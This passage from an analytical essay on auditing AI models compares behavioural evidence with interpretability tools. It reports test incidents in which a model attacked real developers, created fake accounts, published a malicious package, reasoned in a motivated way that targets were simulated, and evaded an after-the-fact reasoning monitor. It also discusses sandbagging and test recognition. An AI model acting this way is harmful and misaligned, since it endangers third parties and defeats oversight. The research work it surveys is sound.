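A further difficulty with AuditBench is that the agent can keep questioning the model. If the agent succeeds more often with a white-box tool, the tool may have supplied information that no conversation would reveal, or it may only have suggested a question that the agent could have asked without it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) is designed to separate these possibilities by fixing what every auditor knows about the model's behaviour.

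One trial used 720 copies of a small language model, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as whether to buy a car given its brand, price and mileage. Each copy had its own randomly chosen rule, a decision tree that used between one and four of the ten fields. The auditing agent saw the model's decisions on ten random inputs, inferred a rule and used it to predict the decisions on other inputs.

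The models also differed in whether and how they were trained to explain their decisions. In one scenario, a model judges whether an AI system will violate a policy, and its rule might depend on how closely people supervise the system, whether they keep logs and how risky the request is. A third of the models learned to give their true rule. Another third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields, such as whether the user is authorised. The rest had no training in explanation.

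Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much internal data could help in such a trial. Let D be the ten labelled examples, V the model's explanation, W the output of a white-box tool, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the listed data as well as X. Then:

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The left-hand side is the gain in accuracy from the tool. I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows the examples, the explanation and the new input. If W adds no information about the decision, this quantity is zero, so the gain is zero too, and the tool's output is dispensable in the sense defined earlier.

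The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always guesses the more probable answer. When it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, it is right 70% of the time. Learning W can therefore improve its accuracy by no more than the average amount by which W changes that probability. Pinsker's inequality bounds that change using the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities, and the average of this divergence is the mutual information.

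For a mutual information of 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, the limit is √0.0025, or five percentage points. The real gain may be much smaller. Suppose the examples and explanation give "yes" a probability of 0.7, and learning W will change this to 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chances. The mutual information is about 0.024, which would allow a gain of up to 11 points. But the best guess is "yes" in both cases, so accuracy doesn't improve. Internals that don't raise accuracy may therefore still be needed, because they would change the odds that a careful auditor should give.

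The limit also depends on how much behaviour the auditor has already seen. If D contained the model's decision on every possible input, Y would follow from D and X, and no white-box tool could add anything. Someone with the weights could also get Y by running the model on X. The trial is informative because the agents haven't seen every decision and aren't allowed to run the model.

### Reading activations and measuring their effects

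The table gives the share of decisions on new inputs that the agents in Pando predicted correctly. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

| What the agent had besides the ten examples | Models without explanations | Models with faithful explanations | Models with misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
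| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself faithfully, the agent reached 81.8% accuracy by reading the explanations, more than with any white-box tool. When the explanations were misleading, reading them made the agent less accurate than having neither explanations nor tools. Gradients and relevance patching, a variant of the gradient method, raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or misleading. The other tools, which were sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, gave no reliable gain. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into scores for words as if that layer were the last.

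To find out why, Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output to calculate an importance score for each field. With relevance patching, whether a field was part of the model's rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the scores. With the logit lens, it accounted for only 2%, while which field was being scored accounted for 47%. The logit lens could show that the model was processing the car's brand but not whether the brand affected the decision, a limitation that probes share.

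A gradient here measures how quickly the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" changes when the numbers that represent an input word are slightly altered. A defender of reduction can point out that this is still a fact about inputs and outputs, if inputs can include numbers that match no actual word and outputs include exact scores. Relevance patching is harder to describe as a fact about behaviour, because it modifies the calculation that runs backward through the network, so its results depend on how the network is built. It outperformed plain gradients by one to four points.

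The gains are also smaller when compared with a better black-box predictor. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. Without access to internals, it was 77.1% accurate for models without explanations, 76.3% for those with faithful ones and 78.5% for those with misleading ones. In the last case, relevance patching was ahead by only 0.2 points. The program had an unfair advantage, since it was built to look for decision trees and the agents didn't know the form of the rule. But the ten examples clearly contained part of what the agents gained from internals, and the agents had failed to extract it.

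Internals were more useful for identifying which fields mattered. On a score that combines precision and recall, relevance patching reached 78.4% for models without explanations, the tree program 68.0% and the agent with only the examples 61.6%. For rules that used four fields, this advantage hardly improved the predictions, because the agent still had to guess the thresholds.

Access to internals helps less as the sample of behaviour grows. With three examples instead of ten, the agent with relevance patching scored about ten points higher than the agent with only the examples, and the lead narrowed as the number of examples rose to fifty. The agents also couldn't choose their examples. If a rule uses only one field, an auditor who can choose inputs will find that field in at most eleven queries by starting from any input and changing one field at a time, moving each number from one end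 of its range to the other.

Planted rules may be a special case, so it matters whether the same tools help with behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected answers that language models gave to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused the answers. In one case, the model Gemma had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the experimenters renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

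They then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a third tool that describes activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. Changing the predictor and spending a night optimising the instructions for each tool made no difference. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the third tool's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

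Tools that only read activations didn't help in Pando either. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, and they excluded experiments that alter activations because these come too close to carrying out the proposed edit. Their result is therefore evidence against three ways of reading internals, but it doesn't settle whether the internals contain the information. They also admit that nobody needs such predictions in practice, since anyone who can query the model can make the edit and observe the result.

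A second experiment in the same paper also tested whether access to internals is dispensable. If a model could use its own internal states to predict its behaviour, it should learn to do so better than another model trained on the same evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the experiment gave no sign that either had useful access to itself beyond the record of its behaviour.

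### An internal test that led to a better output test

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, found something inside language models that the usual output test had missed. They examined whether models treat people differently by gender or race in simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medicine. The usual test for gender changes "male" to "female" in an applicant's profile and compares the results. Cyberey and colleagues removed such words and changed the models' activations instead.

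They first found a steering vector, a direction in the activations that separates masculine from feminine language. For each loan applicant, they removed the activations' existing component along this direction. They then added the vector in amounts from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine) and recorded the probability that the model would call the applicant a bad risk. The slope of this probability with respect to the amount added is the model's sensitivity to gender.

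Changing the word in the profile made Llama 3.1 only 0.7 percentage points less likely to call women a bad risk than men. Steering lowered the probability by 5.1 points per unit. (One unit is half the distance between the two ends, so the figures are not strictly comparable.) To find out whether the larger effect was real, Cyberey and colleagues ran a second output test that gave applicants first names instead of stating their gender. With names used almost exclusively by one gender, the difference was 4.3 points in the same direction. For a version of Llama trained on financial texts, the original test wrongly suggested a slight bias against women, while both steering and names showed a bias in their favour.

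This is good evidence that internals can provide information that a finite sample of behaviour lacks. An auditor who had only the results of the first output test would have predicted almost no effect from names, and the steering result would have corrected that prediction. But an auditor who had thought of using names could have found the bias from the model's outputs alone. Steering helps because the auditor doesn't have to guess which words suggest gender to the model.

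The results for criminal trials are harder to interpret. The models read something a defendant had said, in either African American English or standard American English, and decided whether to convict. For Saul, a model trained on legal texts, conviction rates differed by about 3 points between the dialects. Steering towards "black" raised convictions by about 20 points per unit, but when the prompt stated the defendant's race, convictions were 15 points lower for black defendants than for white ones. A steering vector derived from other texts raised convictions by 5 points instead of 20. Each number measures the response to a different change, and no further output test confirmed the steering result here, so the 20 points should not be treated as the true bias that the other tests had missed.

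Steering can also mislead by altering something other than the intended property, as the parasite features in the previous section did. Cyberey and colleagues checked for this in the credit task by measuring how much other facts, such as credit history, influenced the decisions. Steering changed these influences by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names changed them by as much as 0.07. Steering is therefore unlikely to have simply disrupted the assessment of credit.

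### Models with few inputs

For much simpler models, queries alone can be almost enough. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using 25 facts about each patient from a real clinical trial. They then made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age. The auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, could write code to query a model but could not see inside it.

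The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same audited model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A simple script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws. The language model's instructions didn't say that any flaws had been planted, but they did name the three kinds, so the trial doesn't show how it would cope with an unexpected kind. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count.

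Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks and asked it to write a formula that imitated each one. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% when the auditor had only queries. The difference is negligible, but neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison doesn't show whether access to weights helps an auditor find flaws. Studying the weights of a flawed copy would not have revealed the flaw, because Liu and Yang had added the flaws to the software that returned the predictions, not to the networks themselves.

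Their earlier study is a better test because its networks had learned the flaw. In *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), they simulated patients with bleeding in the brain and trained a network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and in all three without them. It also recovered other planted relationships in all 39 runs on networks with up to 38,401 weights, whether or not it could see the weights. When it had to read the weights without running code, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights. It needed the weights only to repair the network, which a script did more successfully.

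The clinical networks had at most 20 inputs, their outputs changed smoothly as those inputs varied, and the auditor could query many invented patients at once. The auditor could therefore come close to observing the whole function, which no auditor of a language model can do. These results support the view that someone who has seen enough behaviour does not need the internals, and they show that seeing enough is sometimes feasible.

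### What planted properties can show

Researchers plant properties because they need to know the right answer, which nobody does when auditing a released model. But planted properties may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because extra training on one narrow subject often makes that subject show up in a model's activations even when the prompt is unrelated. An auditor then only has to notice something that doesn't belong. In their own examples, though, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter's name, and nothing looked out of place.

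Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points. They made further models by distillation, training them on the answers of models that already had the quirk.

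An AI investigator then tried to identify the quirk from an activation oracle's answers about activations on unrelated prompts. It was right 41% of the time for the directly trained models, 16% for the distilled ones, and 11% for models whose quirk had been part of an earlier and more realistic stage of training. The ranking of the methods varied by quirk and by base model. Most of the better results also required comparison with a copy of the model from before it acquired the quirk, and auditors often don't have such a copy.

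So a tool's success on one planted property is weak evidence that it will work on another model, even one with the same quirk at the same strength. But internals still seem useful. When the investigator had only the models' ordinary answers to unrelated prompts, it could hardly ever guess the quirk, and I would count even 11% as an improvement on that. The models' answers to questions about food or submarines would have revealed the quirk, but the investigator didn't know to ask about them.

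Auditing trials also select for properties that show in behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each model in AuditBench displayed its hidden behaviour in situations designed to bring it out, and Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their planted rule on at least 95% of test inputs. Without these checks, the researchers couldn't be sure that the training had worked, but the checks also ensure that the right inputs would reveal every planted property. Such trials can measure how much internals help an auditor who has not found those inputs, but they cannot test whether a model might have a goal that shows in no output. They therefore add nothing to the philosophical arguments about definitional reduction.

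Finding the right inputs can still be impossible in practice. In the sandbagging game, the researchers used password-locking, which makes a model show its full ability only when the prompt contains a certain password. Auditors may not find behaviour that depends on rare inputs with any feasible number of queries, and an auditor who has never tried the password is in the same position as someone with Hempel's coin that never touches water. Access to internals would be most valuable here, but the trials so far give little reason to rely on it. The auditors in that game had deception probes as well as the models' answers, but still misclassified four of the five models.

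## Evidence from investigations of deployed and frontier models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Unlike in studies of password-locked models, nobody had planted a behaviour for auditors to find. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In one run the model went outside the exercise, tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

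In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, it was mistaken, and if not, it knowingly attacked strangers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI's researchers were still unsure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". It may also have believed something in between. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes reasoning in which the model accepted that GitHub, which hosted the project, was real, but still treated the developers as part of the test.

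The investigators had finite samples of three kinds of evidence: the model's actions and answers, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), and its activations. The chain of thought is also an output, although many services hide it from users. Only the activations require white-box access.

### Replaying the attack

We can't infer what the model believed from the attack alone, for the same reason that we can't infer Ann and Bob's beliefs about rain from their umbrellas. A model that cares about strangers but thinks the maintainer is fictional would attack, and so would a model that knows the maintainer is real and doesn't care. But the first model should stop when it learns that the maintainer is real, while the second should continue.

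Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses to its actions. In separate runs, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the task's scope.

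After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it went on attacking. With all 16 additions, it continued in 25 of 25 runs, either preparing an attack or carrying one out. With a further section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 86–100% without the prohibition and 3–31% with it.

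This makes it hard to explain the attack as the result of a simple lack of information. The effect of the prohibition is weaker evidence about the model's beliefs, because an order not to attack is a reason to stop whether the maintainer is a real person or a prop. The model responded much more strongly to the order than to facts that should have made the order unnecessary.

The comparison doesn't show what the model believed when it attacked, because its answers came from separate runs and weren't stable. When Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted the attacking runs after every turn to ask about the maintainer, the model said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though the summary contained all 16 additions. The model may have believed at first that the maintainer was real and then changed its mind. It may also not have considered this at all, since only 11% to 57%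 of the attacks, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The replays were in fact simulations, so a model that suspected this would have been right.

The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and actions was clear in just three. Schwitzgebel's account of half-belief fits these models fairly well, since they resemble the man who keeps driving to his old office.

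### Bad arguments on one side

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons that models gave when asked if the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers have such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that the solution was to attack the maintainer.

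All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to finish its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the maintainer was real and invalid arguments were therefore more likely to support the false conclusion anyway. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes, which is better evidence because it makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation. The count covers only the models' answers, though a preliminary look at Mythos 5's written reasoning found similar errors.

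### Anthropic's change of mind

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic in July, described Claude models that had broken into real systems during tests. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's explanation was that the models apparently took their targets for part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said it believed.

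In the most serious of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. For the September assessment, Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record, sometimes after editing what it had seen, and examined its activations.

| What Anthropic measured in Mythos 5 | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
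| How often it took what it saw as a sign of the real internet | 1% of actions during the incident; 79% when fresh copies of the model judged each piece of evidence alone | Written reasoning, compared with answers |
| How often it admitted possible real-world effects when asked | Up to about 88% soon after it decided on the upload; near zero when it published the package | Answers |
| The same, if the question was described as a private note | 27%, against 13% otherwise | Answers |
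| Effect of stronger signs that the internet was real, shortly before the decision | It wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but left the exercise about 45% of the time either way | Written reasoning and actions |
| Effect of one line stating outright that a host was on the public internet | It never uploaded by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs | Actions |
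| Traces of words like "probably" while it called its surroundings simulated | 11.6% of positions in the text, against 8.2% in a matched control | Activations |
| Signs that it registered its surroundings as real while calling them simulated | 44 of 234 actions | Activations |

The first result compares the model's answers to a direct question with its unprompted remarks. In 27% of actions, its reasoning didn't address the question at all. Even excluding those actions, the model read the evidence as real less than 2% of the time. So it could recognise the evidence, but the long context changed how it interpreted that evidence. This doesn't show that the model secretly knew the truth during the incident.

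When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic's investigators also asked why it was going ahead. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5% to at most 2%, although it had learned nothing new. The two answers can't both be honest reports of the same belief, but the exchange doesn't show which was wrong.

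The result for the outright statement seems to conflict with AISI's replays, in which 16 additions made no difference. The position of the information may explain this. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task in the latest message, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped only 40% of the time. AISI's additions were in a summary that was further back with every turn. The attacks also differed, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the question of what the model believed during an incident of many hours may have different answers for different points in the incident.

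In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, which is a finding about actions. Anthropic also called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The record of actions isn't enough to support this judgement, since we don't normally call people dishonest for lying to a character in a game. The model must also have believed the maintainer was a real person, or had no good excuse for failing to believe it. The second is much easier to support from the evidence.

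### Reading doubt from activations

Anthropic used two white-box tools to look for unstated doubts in Mythos 5. The template lens, which produced the figures for words like "probably", compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of text. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, but the autoencoder's description of its activations referred to a real one.

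The description may not reflect the model's conclusion, so it isn't enough to show that the written reasoning misrepresents that conclusion. A genuine payment page may produce activations typical of genuine payment pages whatever the model concludes about it. As with any probe, the description could reflect information that the model didn't use. Anthropic also warns that these autoencoders can produce fabricated details.

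The strength of the evidence from the 44 cases depends on how often the tool would report "real" by mistake. If it did so for 15% of passages, we would expect about 35 false readings among the 234 actions, and 44 would be unremarkable. At 5%, we would expect about 12, and 44 would be strong evidence. The matched control for the template lens handles this problem better, but the difference was small.

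Anthropic found a further hint in the model's answers to questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described the model's actions as harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the phrase may merely describe the text, if the model was writing an argument for continuing. It calls the white-box evidence inconclusive on its own and puts more trust in written reasoning and answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is sensible for now, although the same kinds of evidence misled Anthropic in July.

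The system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, included interpretability evidence that the model registered its reckless actions as transgressive, and it came out before Anthropic disclosed these incidents in July. Whether the model registered its actions as transgressive is a separate question from whether it thought a particular person was real. Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

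### One run and many replays

A single run can also make a model look better than it is. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that Anthropic called stopping in this way the behaviour it most wanted to see, but warned against drawing conclusions from isolated incidents.

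The research model's beliefs seemed to matter. It never stopped when the investigators made the company look fictitious, and always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. But even the 5.5% is hard to interpret. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but if the chances were closely linked, it might almost never stop.

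Investigators can rerun a model from the same moment, which they can't do with a person, to test what would have happened if it had seen something else. But all the reruns share the same history, so 25 reruns are continuations of one incident and provide little evidence about how often such incidents occur. They also don't give investigators a known answer to check their conclusions against, as a trial with a planted property does. Investigators know that the maintainer was real, but they have no independent record of what the model believed.

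A single case can still refute a general claim. One run showed that Mythos 5 would attack a stranger under these conditions, whatever it believed. Another run exposed a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nothing was at risk. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

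### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 invented hacking challenges to find out whether the July attack was a freak event. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were much lower for Anthropic's newer models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would behave as intended. They may have become better behaved, or they may only have become better at recognising situations in which they should behave well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI favour different explanations. Anthropic's September assessment offers some support for better training as the explanation, because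 adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues do not think they can tell the explanations apart.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show how often it recognises a test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, its answers identified an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question itself may have prompted the idea. This discrepancy is the main reason to look for recognition in the activations.

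For the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Anthropic again measured and inhibited such recognition for the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer considers this work on unspoken recognition among the most innovative parts of the Mythos system card.

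If a model misbehaves more after researchers suppress the direction linked to recognising a test, that suggests recognition had been restraining it. The experiment needs a control because any large enough change to the activations can make a model erratic. Researchers usually alter a random direction by the same amount, and misconduct should increase clearly more when they suppress the recognition direction. Even then, that direction might also represent general suspicion or caution, and losing caution may be enough to make the model misbehave. If the model's behaviour does not change, it may have recognised the test through another direction that the researchers did not suppress.

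Despite these problems, such experiments address a limitation of ordinary tests. Testers want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, but they can observe few such runs if the model is good at spotting tests. By suppressing this recognition inside the model, researchers try to estimate how it would behave without it. In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised an evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

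### Monitors without a full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in its December 2026 priorities update that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been hard to obtain. Tools that turn activations into text had been more successful, and monitors that Anthropic runs in production now build on them. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

A monitor of this kind is useful if it helps identify harmful runs that the model's actions and written reasoning would not have revealed, and if it raises few enough false alarms that people keep checking them. Anthropic can measure both on runs where the harm is known, even if nobody can say what the model believed, such as whether Mythos 5 ever really thought that the maintainer was a persona.
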